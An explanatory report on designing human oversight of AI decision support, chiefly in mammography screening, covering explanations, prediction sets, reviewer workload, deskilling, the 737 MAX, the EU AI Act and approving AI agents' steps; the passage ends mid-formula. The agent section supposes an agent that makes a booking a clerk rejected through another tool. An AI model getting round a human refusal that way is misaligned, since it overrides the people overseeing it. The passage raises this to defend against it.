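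Explanations may do more for people with the knowledge to check them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases to diagnose. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, raising its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. In cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format could have mattered most, so it doesn't settle whether the reasoning itself helped.

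The wider literature on medical images is more favourable to explanations. In the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinicians' decision-making reported that explanations helped. Only six studies measured safety, and two of those reported harm. A designer who adds explanations should therefore check how they affect people's decisions when the model is wrong. People seem to learn which explanations to believe only if they later find out the right answers.

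### Evidence without a verdict

An explanation usually mixes evidence, reasoning and a conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues separated them in *Human-AI Complementarity*, their Google DeepMind study of fact-checking. Their model took a sentence from an AI system's answer and split it into claims. It then searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

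The researchers focused mainly on 280 of 1,918 sentences, where this confidence was 62% or lower. The model was right on only 60.5% of them. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people recruited online, checked such sentences and could do their own research. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the model's output.

Only the group that saw the search results and quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, was significantly more accurate than the unassisted group. When the model's hidden verdict was right, this group scored 79.3%, against 71.3% without assistance. When the verdict was wrong, it scored 64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored about 86% when the model was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments neither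 helped nor hurt accuracy, perhaps because raters gave up on reading so much text.

Jain and colleagues then used people's majority answers for the 280 sentences and the model's answers for the rest. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 87.7% for the model alone, 89.3% with unassisted people and 91.3% with people who had the evidence. Some of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the combination reached 90.3% with practised people who had no assistance. By then the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing people the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no assistance.

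The researchers had warned participants in several places that the model's material could mislead them, but this evidently wasn't enough. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a similar warning on medical students and found it ineffective.

Evidence can help only people who look at it. In earlier experiments that put sources behind links, people clicked the links only about a quarter of the time. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put two documents inside the task window instead, and 64% of their 208 participants opened both for every claim. The share was 83% among people who had no written explanation and about 56% among those who had one, so an explanation can lead people to skip the evidence it summarises. The explanations didn't change how often people used the model's answer. They used it 73% of the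 time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Every group could open the documents, though, so the experiment can't show how much the documents contributed.

These results come from fact-checking, where a quotation gives people information they might not have found. A radiologist already has the mammogram, so a mark on it adds less. The closest equivalent to a quotation would be something she might not otherwise have looked at, such as the same area in an image from three years earlier.

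### Prediction sets

People can treat the top entry in a list of candidate answers as a verdict, even though a list seems to put less pressure on them than a single answer. Spitzer and colleagues showed some radiologists five diagnoses in order of likelihood. When the first was wrong, these radiologists gave it as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis. The model was wrong on different cases in the two formats, which may explain part of the gap. Studies of shorter lists have had mixed results. Shi, Christ and colleagues found that people became much worse at correcting Claude Sonnet's errors after seeing up to three candidates, but Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found no such drop when they showed people GPT-5-mini's top two.

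A list of fixed length also gives no sign of how uncertain the model is. A prediction set grows when the model is unsure and shrinks when it isn't. Developers usually build one by *conformal prediction*, which needs a trained classifier and *n* other cases with known answers. For each of these cases, the developer calculates a score,

*s* = 1 − *p*(correct answer),

which is high when the classifier gave the correct answer a low probability. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate α, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and finds the one in position

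*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

If this score is *q*, the set for a new case contains every answer whose probability is at least 1 − *q*.

With 99 old cases and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.88. Then any answer with a probability of at least 12% goes into the set. If the classifier gives a rash 55% for eczema, 25% for psoriasis, 14% for ringworm and 6% for Lyme disease, the set contains the first three. If it gives another rash 96% for eczema, the set contains only eczema. As long as new patients resemble the old ones, at least 90% of sets will contain the right answer. The 90% is an average over all patients, so the rate could be much lower for a rare disease.

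*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposes requiring people to choose from the prediction set. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) points out that people who could choose outside the set would do well only if they knew when to do so. People find this very hard to judge. The restriction removes that judgement and leaves them with fewer wrong answers to choose from.

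The best set may be less likely than another to contain the right answer. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time without help. The invented figures below show what might happen as the sets get smaller.

| Sets that contain the right answer | Doctor's accuracy on those sets | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 76% |
| 88% | 90% | 79% |
| 75% | 98% | 74% |

The developer should choose the middle row, even though those sets mislead the doctor more often than the first row's do.

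In experiments reported in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), people did better when they had to choose from the prediction set than when they could go outside it. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often.

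*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) objects on theoretical grounds that nobody has defined the best way for a person to use a prediction set. A doctor can combine a probability with her own evidence by Bayes' rule, but a bare set of three diseases doesn't tell her which is likeliest. Forcing her to choose from the set limits this problem, but then she can't correct a set that leaves out the right answer. It would be hard to defend restricting her to eczema, psoriasis and ringworm when her patient remembers a tick bite, which suggests Lyme disease. A hospital would have to let her choose a diagnosis outside the set, and would then lose part of the benefit of restricting her choice.

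Prediction sets add almost nothing for a mammogram, because the only options are "recall" and "don't recall". A set containing one option is the same as giving a single answer, and a set containing both doesn't help the person choose.

### Who answers first

Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people think about a model's suggestion before accepting it. They borrowed the idea of *cognitive forcing* from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause interrupts a doctor's quick judgement. Their 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. In two groups the suggestion appeared at once, in one of them with a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. Three other groups had a forcing design:

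- The suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- The participant answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- The participant waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

Together, the forcing designs significantly reduced people's acceptance of wrong suggestions, though they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy mental effort, which is a problem if other people need the protection most.

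Forcing takes time as well. For a radiologist who has about a minute for each mammogram, a 30-second wait on each of 10,000 a year would add up to 83 hours. If she resents the delay, she may answer email instead of thinking about the case. A unit should probably save forcing for the cases where a second thought is most likely to matter.

Asking people to answer before they see the model's suggestion is popular, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Xu, Hu and colleagues had half their participants diagnose each image before seeing the suggestion, and the other half see the suggestion first and then reconsider without it. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, for the public and for physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people who saw the suggestion first deferred to it more. Among the public, the increase was about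 eight percentage points and not statistically significant. Among physicians, it was largest for those given language-model explanations, at 19 points.

The measure of deference was also crude. It classed people as deferential if they were never right when the model was wrong, but the model was wrong on only two or three images per person. Someone who didn't recognise those diseases would count as deferential.

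A better reason for a radiologist to answer first is that the unit then has a record of her independent judgement. It can use this record to measure opportunity and risk, and to see which decisions the model changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms, saw a model's output and read them again. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings but their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. Without the first reading, nobody could have seen that the model mostly made them surer of what they already thought. Some of the change may have come from rereading alone, since no group reread the images without the model.

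### Fourteen heuristics for joint activity

Most of these experiments change one feature of a screen at a time. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives broader guidance for *joint activity*, meaning any task to which more than one person or machine contributes. It presents 14 rules of thumb, drawn from a review of 120 articles and grouped by which of five functions each is meant to support.

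| Function | Heuristics |
|---|---|
| Event detection | 1. Make signals easy to identify and tell apart. 2. Arrange data so that unusual events form a visibly different pattern. |
| Sensemaking | 3. Match the display to the complexity and uncertainty of the situation. 4. Show current data beside past values, expectations and related data. |
| Adaptability | 5. Make the technology no more assertive than it needs to be. 6. Let people take full control. 7. Let people do more or less of the work, at the pace it requires. |
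| Perspective-shifting | 8. Show the big picture and the details together. 9. Make it easy to move between views and compare them. |
| Coordination | 10. Explain how the machine generally turns data into outputs. 11. Explain its current output. 12. Show what mode it is in and what would change that. 13. Make its next actions predictable. 14. Reveal when it is out of step with the world. |

Some of these heuristics are ordinary good practice. For example, a marathon runner's low resting heart rate may keep setting off a hospital alarm, and a nurse who sees the patient's usual rate beside the current one (heuristic 4) will know that the threshold is wrong for this patient. Two of the heuristics need more explanation.

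The fifth depends on a scale of *assertiveness*, meaning how strongly a machine pushes its output on the person. The screening examples here are invented.

| Step | What it might mean in breast screening |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The software shows the radiologist nothing. |
| Displaying | It shows all the images without suggesting which matter. |
| Highlighting | It draws her attention to one area. |
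| Recommending | It advises recall, or hides images that it considers irrelevant. |
| Interrupting | It shows a message that she must dismiss before continuing. |
| Hard stop | It won't let her close the case until a colleague has looked. |
| Takeover | It sends the recall letter itself. |

Hiding images counts as recommending because it conveys a judgement about what matters, even though the radiologist may never notice it. Jalaeian and colleagues treat anything a machine infers as at least moderately assertive, so a classifier's outline belongs higher on the scale than its modest appearance suggests. They advise designers to stay low on the scale because a forceful interjection does more damage when it is wrong. They give no rule for when a danger justifies going higher, so the unit has to work that out from how often the model is right and the consequences of each error.

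The fourteenth heuristic deals with failures that the machine can't detect. If mud covers a self-driving car's sensor, the car may register obstacles on a clear road, with nothing in its data to indicate an error. A confidence score is little help, because it comes from the same mistaken system. The display should show people the actual situation, how the machine is interpreting it and why, and where the two differ. This means putting the machine's output next to information it didn't use, so that a person can notice the mismatch.

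This agrees well with the fact-checking results, where people did best with material they could judge for themselves. The evidence gives less support to the eleventh heuristic, which is to explain each output so that users can verify it, because in several of the experiments explanations led people to accept errors.

Jalaeian and colleagues revised the heuristics twice with practitioners. Eight practitioners used an early version to evaluate five designs, and then 13 others each rated how well two technologies followed a revised version. These exercises tested whether designers could understand and apply the heuristics. Nobody has yet shown that screens following them lead to better decisions, and the researchers call for tests in practice.

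### Redesigning an alert

Suppose a screening unit's software shows an alert whenever a radiologist opens a mammogram with a high score. A red box with the text "High risk. Recall recommended." covers part of the image. A paragraph of generated explanation and a warning that AI can make mistakes appear below the text. She has to dismiss the box before continuing.

The first change, as in the earlier plan for the unit, is to show her the alert only after she has read the images and decided against recall. At present she knows the model's opinion before she looks at the images, so the unit can't tell whether she agrees with the model or is just following it.

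The alert should then show her the suspicious area instead of telling her what to do. The software outlines the spot and places the same area from her patient's previous mammogram beside it, without covering anything. She can accept a verdict without examining the image, but with an outline she has to work out for herself what the spot is. The outline may still draw her attention away from the rest of the breast, which is another reason for her to read the whole image first.

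The display should leave out the explanatory paragraph, because fluent text can be just as convincing when the model is wrong. A short label such as "cluster of calcium specks" can stay, since she can check it in seconds.

The unit should also replace the warning about mistakes, which applies to every case and so doesn't help her judge this one. A better line would be "This score uses today's images only. It does not use earlier mammograms, symptoms or history." She might otherwise assume the score accounts for a lump that only she has read about.

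Finally, the screen needs to reveal when the model has stopped working properly. It could show the share of women the model has flagged this week beside the usual share. If the share jumps from 5% to 9% just after the unit installs a new X-ray machine, the most likely explanation is that the model is misreading the new images. No single alert would reveal this, and the model's confidence scores might not change.

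The extra work is modest. If the model flags 500 of 10,000 women in a year and the radiologist has already decided to recall 200 of them, she has to review the other 300 cases again. At 40 seconds each, that takes three hours and 20 minutes.

However, the new alert can only add recalls, because it never prompts her to reconsider one. The unit could also prompt her when she recalls a woman with a very low score. But if that prompt were mistaken, it might lead her to dismiss a cancer, which by the unit's figures could be 49 times as bad as a needless recall.

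## Giving the person time, skill and authority to overrule the model

A better alert gives the radiologist something she can check, but checking it only helps if she can change what happens next. For that, she needs information that doesn't come from the model, enough time to use it, the skill to recognise an error, the power to overrule the model, and no penalty for doing so. A policy that "a radiologist makes the final decision" guarantees none of these. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that placing a nurse at the end of a workflow doesn't show that her review was informed, timely or independent, or that she could have interrupted the process.

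A screening unit can turn each condition into something it can check.

| Condition | What to check | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Which images and notes she can open without using the model | The screen shows only the areas the model marked |
| Time | Minutes she has per mammogram, against the minutes a full check takes | She closes most cases before the earlier images could have loaded |
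| Skill | Her accuracy without the model, including on scans it gets wrong | Nobody has measured it since the model arrived |
| Power to overrule | What happens to the recall letter after an override | A manager or the software can reverse her decision without telling her |
| No penalty | The extra work an override causes, and who has to answer for a mistake | Agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a form |

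Penalties are easy to miss because few hospitals would punish an override openly. If a radiologist has about one minute per mammogram and the form for explaining an override takes two, every override uses up the time for two other women. Blame can also discourage overrides. Suppose a committee investigates whenever the radiologist clears a woman whom the model flagged and who turns out to have cancer, but treats a cancer that she and the model both missed as a software problem. She then has a good reason to agree with the model whatever she sees. The unit should review both kinds of miss in the same way and make the reason for an override a single optional line. It can also monitor how often she overrides the model, but it can't tell from that number alone whether she was right to.

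### How many cases a person can check

Suppose *n* cases arrive each hour and a real check takes *m* minutes. If *k* reviewers each spend *t* minutes of the hour checking, the share of cases they can check is

*k* × *t* / (*n* × *m*), up to a maximum of 100%.

Suppose a radiologist receives 40 mammograms an hour with the model's marks on them. She needs three minutes to search each image, compare it with earlier ones and read the notes, and she can keep this up for 50 minutes of each hour. Checking all 40 would take 120 minutes, so she can check only about 17 of them, or 42%. The model in effect makes the decision on the other 23, even though her name is on them.

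If she corrects 60% of the model's errors in an unhurried test but has time to check only 42% of cases, she will correct about 25% of its errors at work. If she instead spends 75 seconds on every mammogram, the share she corrects will depend on how much her accuracy falls when she hurries, which the unit would have to measure.

The formula gives 2.4, so checking all 40 properly would take three radiologists. If the unit can't afford them, it could use a routing rule to choose the 17 where she is most likely to help, and say that nobody checks the rest. This is better than having her sign off on all 40, because the managers will at least know which decisions depend on the model alone.

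Averages are too optimistic where cases arrive at random and can't wait, as hospital alarms do. For one reviewer whose checking times vary widely, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins as

*m* × load / (1 − load),

where the load is the share of her time that checking would take up. With three-minute checks, the wait is 12 minutes at a load of 80% and 57 minutes at 95%. A manager who sees 20% of her time unused may want to fill it, but that spare time is what allows her to respond before it's too late.

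### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners could overrule an automatic system, but the system could act again seconds later. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface on the tail. The pilots were in the same position as anyone who can stop a machine only after it has started to act, although MCAS did not use machine learning.

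The crashes killed 346 people, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by US accident investigators, describes what happened from the preliminary evidence. On each flight a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS pushed it down. A pilot could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. On the Lion Air flight in Indonesia, this happened more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew responded each time, but did not fully counter the last few movements.

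Pilots could also cut the power to the stabiliser's motor with a separate pair of switches. A different crew had done this on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, after several unwanted stabiliser movements, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew apparently did it too, but by then the stabiliser was already forcing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The flight data suggest that the motor had power again shortly before the crash, and MCAS acted once more.

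Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a failure and respond at once. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off. On the real flights, a device shook the captain's control column while warnings appeared that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB described a gap between the assumptions behind the aircraft's approval and what these crews faced. According to KTVQ, a Montana television station, Boeing had assumed a response time of about four seconds. But Fortune (2020) reports that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in 2012, and concluded that the result could be "catastrophic".

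*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, compares this version of MCAS with an earlier one on a military refuelling aircraft.

| | Military tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors that MCAS used | At least two | One at a time |
| How often it could act | Once per activation | Repeatedly |
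| How pilots could deactivate it | Pull back on the stick | Carry out an emergency procedure |

During development, Boeing also increased MCAS's maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It had rejected adding a light to show when MCAS was active, and it did not tell pilots about the system.

The earlier Lion Air crew survived the same fault, so pilots did have the power to overrule the system, but using it depended on diagnosing an unfamiliar problem among several alarms. The tanker's pilots would not have needed that diagnosis. Jalaeian and colleagues advise designers to defer to people and let them adjust how involved they are, and the 737 MAX shows that this control also has to last. A screening unit should test this by overriding a recall, rerunning the model on the same woman and checking whether the recall letter still goes out.

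### Losing skill and keeping it

A person who overrules a model has to be good at the task without it, and Bainbridge warned in 1983 that skill decays without use. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software can draw a box around possible polyps, which are growths that sometimes become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced this software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, summarises their results.

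The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the introduction of AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

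So chance is an unlikely explanation, but that doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. Centres weren't assigned to use the software or go without it, so there was no comparison group to show whether the fall would have happened anyway. The patients, season or workload may also have differed between the two periods. The review found no other direct evidence of this kind of loss.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no significant loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

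| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

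The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks, though. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a change from 30% to 35% takes nearly 1,400 colonoscopies in each phase. The trial had that many across all doctors, but neither experience group did on its own. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill. A hospital can't tell from these studies whether its staff will lose skill, so it should measure how well they work without the model.

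In the screening plan where the radiologist reads first, she practises unaided on every mammogram. If the model reads first, the unit could hide the model's output for one session in ten. To protect the women screened in that session, the unit could run the model afterwards and show her any disagreements before sending the result letters. Nobody knows whether one session in ten is enough, but these sessions would also provide the measurements needed to find out.

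Even skilled observers tend to miss things that are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known results to the normal workload of a screening practice, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the added mammograms. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. If people checking a model have the same difficulty, as seems likely, they would catch a smaller share of its errors as it improved.

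Some airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags, then show the operator straight away whether she spotted them. A screening unit could do the same with old scans that show cancers the model missed. Adding 100 a year to 10,000 mammograms would raise the share with cancer from 0.6% to about 1.6%. The person reading them would need less than two extra hours a year and would get immediate feedback on her decisions. The software must mark these scans so that they can't trigger a real letter to a patient.

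New staff could practise on the model's known failures before they start. The practice set should also include similar scans that the model read correctly. If a radiologist sees only the model's mistakes in dense tissue, she may learn to reject everything it reports there, and overrule more correct readings than incorrect ones. The unit has to rebuild the set after each model update, because the new version may fail on different scans.

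### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and policing. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider has to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

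- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

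These duties cover most of the five conditions but leave two vague. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, though a regulator could argue that "support" includes enough staff. Neither explicitly protects a person who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong. The requirement for a safe state is useful because stopping a system can still leave people in danger. The Ethiopian pilots had a way to stop MCAS, but after they used it, the aircraft was still forcing its nose towards the ground.

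Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. A mammogram classifier will usually fall under the later date because it counts as a medical device. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

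One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. These are supposed to turn the Act's general duties into specifications that a company can follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A hospital will have to work out for itself how many minutes count as effective oversight.

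### When oversight is only nominal

Some critics think duties of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the policies make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and answer objections by pointing to the person who reviews its output. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

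The reviewer may also take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such a person a *moral crumple zone*, because the person absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. A radiologist who signs off 40 mammograms an hour can't check them all, but her signature makes her look responsible for every one. Companies don't always escape blame. Investigators of the 737 MAX crashes put much of the responsibility on Boeing and its regulator, though the fullest account took an 18-month congressional inquiry.

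Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop" and compare its use to greenwashing. Being "in the loop" can mean that a person receives information, as when a colleague copies her into an email, or that she controls what happens. A company can mean the first and let customers assume the second. Wilson and colleagues also point out that some rights under EU data-protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a small human contribution may be enough to remove those rights. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

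They go too far when they infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs did worse than the model alone where the model was better than the person. That doesn't mean that pairs with strong models did worse than pairs with weak ones. Their practical advice is sound, however. Anyone who hears that a system has a human in the loop should ask how the person affects its decisions and what evidence there is for that effect.

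There is still a reasonable case for requiring human oversight. The European rules name automation bias and require that reviewers have training and authority, so they don't assume a reviewer will be effective. If a hospital gives its radiologist neither, the failure is the hospital's, which makes it harder to blame her. She can also use the law to argue for more time or staff. And patients may want someone who can hear their objections and reconsider, even if that person is no more accurate than the model.

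Green's argument is strongest against a duty that an organisation can meet just by naming a reviewer, and much weaker against one that requires evidence that the reviewer can detect and correct errors. Article 14 could become either kind of duty, depending on the standards and on how strictly regulators enforce the word "effectively". Abolishing the duty wouldn't make agencies test their algorithms more carefully, so adding Green's demand for evidence to it seems better than removing the reviewer.

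### Approving the actions of an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a booking system. A person often oversees the agent by approving each step. Suppose a screening unit uses an agent to arrange follow-up appointments for 50 women a week, and the agent asks a clerk for permission six times per woman, or 300 times a week. The clerk would need two and a half hours a week to check these requests properly at 30 seconds each, but only ten minutes to click "approve" every two seconds.

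*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many harmless ones. It does more harm on longer tasks. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a serious error, a 50-step task has about a 39% chance of at least one. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors lowers the chance that any get through to about 10%. If fatigue means he catches only 30%, that chance rises to about 30%.

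Data from coding agents suggest that people stop approving steps one by one as they gain experience. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission. This could be due to fatigue, or to most requests being harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in, which may well be a better use of their attention. But the figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

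Alternatively, the clerk can approve a plan before the agent starts. He might read "book each woman into the first free slot within two weeks, then send a letter" and notice that some of the women need an interpreter, which he could easily miss while approving 300 separate steps that each look reasonable. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues saw the same problem in the conversation that a model divided into gardening tasks.

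However, the clerk can't catch mistakes by reading the plan if the agent hasn't made them yet, such as confusing two patients with the same name. The agent may also depart from the plan when it finds something unexpected. The clerk should approve the plan, let the agent prepare the bookings, and then check all 50 in one table before any letters go out. At 30 seconds each, this takes 25 minutes. Actions that are easy to undo can go ahead without his approval, and the software can block actions the agent never needs, such as deleting a patient's record.

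The five conditions apply here too. The table should come from the booking system, because the agent's own summary would repeat its mistakes. The clerk needs to know the clinic well enough to recognise a bad booking. His manager shouldn't count a stopped run against him, even if it delays the letters by a day. If he stops the agent halfway, the software should release any appointments the women don't yet know about.

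His refusal also has to stay in force. If he rejects a booking and the agent then makes the same one through another tool, he is in much the same position as the Lion Air pilots. The software should block the result he rejected, whichever command the agent uses to reach it.

There is little evidence yet on how well any of this works in hospitals. El Arab and colleagues found 28 reports on agents and related systems in nursing, 13 of which described systems that met all their criteria for an agent. Only two of those 13 tested nurses working with the system in live care. None of the 28 examined who was held accountable after an AI error or how a patient could get redress.

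## Comparing the person, the model and the pair

A screening unit could give its radiologists a good display, enough time and real authority, and still get worse decisions than the model would make alone. An experiment can test for this by comparing radiologists alone, the model alone, and radiologists with the model.

Many studies leave out the person, the model or the pair. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists the common comparisons as physicians against a model, physicians with and without a model, and a model with and without physicians. None of these can show complementarity by itself. A model's benchmark score can't replace a test of the pair. *ChatBench* is a set of answers to 396 questions, given by people alone, two language models alone, and people in conversation with a model. The models' accuracy when working alone did not predict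 how accurate people were when using them.

### The same cases in three conditions

The unit should take its test scans from its own clinic and exclude any that the developer used in training. As before, it has to add extra scans that show cancer and weight the results. Weighting corrects the totals, but it does not correct for radiologists missing fewer cancers when cancers are common. If possible, the unit should mix the test scans into the ordinary workload, as Evans and colleagues did.

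The ground truth should not depend on the model's output or the participants' answers. If experts grade written answers, they shouldn't know which condition each came from.

Half the radiologists then read the first half of the scans alone and the second half with the model, and the others do the reverse. Every scan gets readings in both conditions, and no radiologist sees a scan twice. The unit also runs the same version of the model on every scan, with the threshold it would use if the model worked alone.

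In a sequential design, which takes less work, each radiologist reads a scan alone, then sees the model's output and answers again. But a second look can help even without a model. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases unaided and then again on the same day with a model's suggestions, so any improvement includes the benefit of thinking twice. A group that rereads without the model would separate the two effects. The experiment also has to follow the order of the planned work. A sequential experiment doesn't test a system that will show the model's marks from the start, which researchers call concurrent reading.

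Few hospitals have compared unaided clinicians with a fixed language model on their own cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports no known publication of the basic four-way table from such a comparison, with counts of the cases where both were right, only the clinician was right, only the model was right, or both were wrong.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

The invented results below are for 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. The cost column counts a needless recall as 1 and a missed cancer as 49, the ratio from the earlier example.

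| Who decides | Cancers missed | Needless recalls | Accuracy | Cost of errors | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 12 | 500 | 94.9% | 1,088 | 167 hours |
| Best radiologist | 7 | 420 | 95.7% | 763 | 167 hours |
| Model | 15 | 345 | 96.4% | 1,080 | None |
| Average radiologist with model | 8 | 450 | 95.4% | 842 | 208 hours |
| Two radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements | 6 | 380 | 96.1% | 674 | 350 hours |

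The model raises the average radiologist's accuracy from 94.9% to 95.4%, as a vendor could truthfully announce, but the model alone is right 96.4% of the time. The pair therefore shows augmentation but not complementarity when judged by accuracy. It does show complementarity when errors are weighted by how bad they are, because it misses fewer cancers than the radiologist or the model alone. Accuracy doesn't reflect this advantage because it counts all errors equally, and needless recalls greatly outnumber misses. A unit that has already settled how bad each error is should use the weighted measure.

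The best radiologist does better alone than the average radiologist does with the model, but that matters only if she could read all the scans, which she probably can't. It would be more useful to know whether she also improves with the model. Her lead is also likely to shrink on new scans, because the top scorer in a test has usually had some luck.

The committee is a stronger alternative. If the unit already uses two readers and a third to settle disagreements, replacing them with one radiologist and the model would save 142 hours but result in two more missed cancers. An experiment that compared the pair only with a single reader would not show this tradeoff.

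With five rows and two measures, a researcher who chooses the comparison after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the pair wins. Before anyone reads a scan, the unit should write down its measure, its baseline and the smallest gain worth having.

### Testing the difference

Since the same scans appear in every condition, the analyst should compare results scan by scan. Suppose the pair is right on *b* scans that the model gets wrong, and wrong on *c* scans that the model gets right, out of *n*. The difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is about

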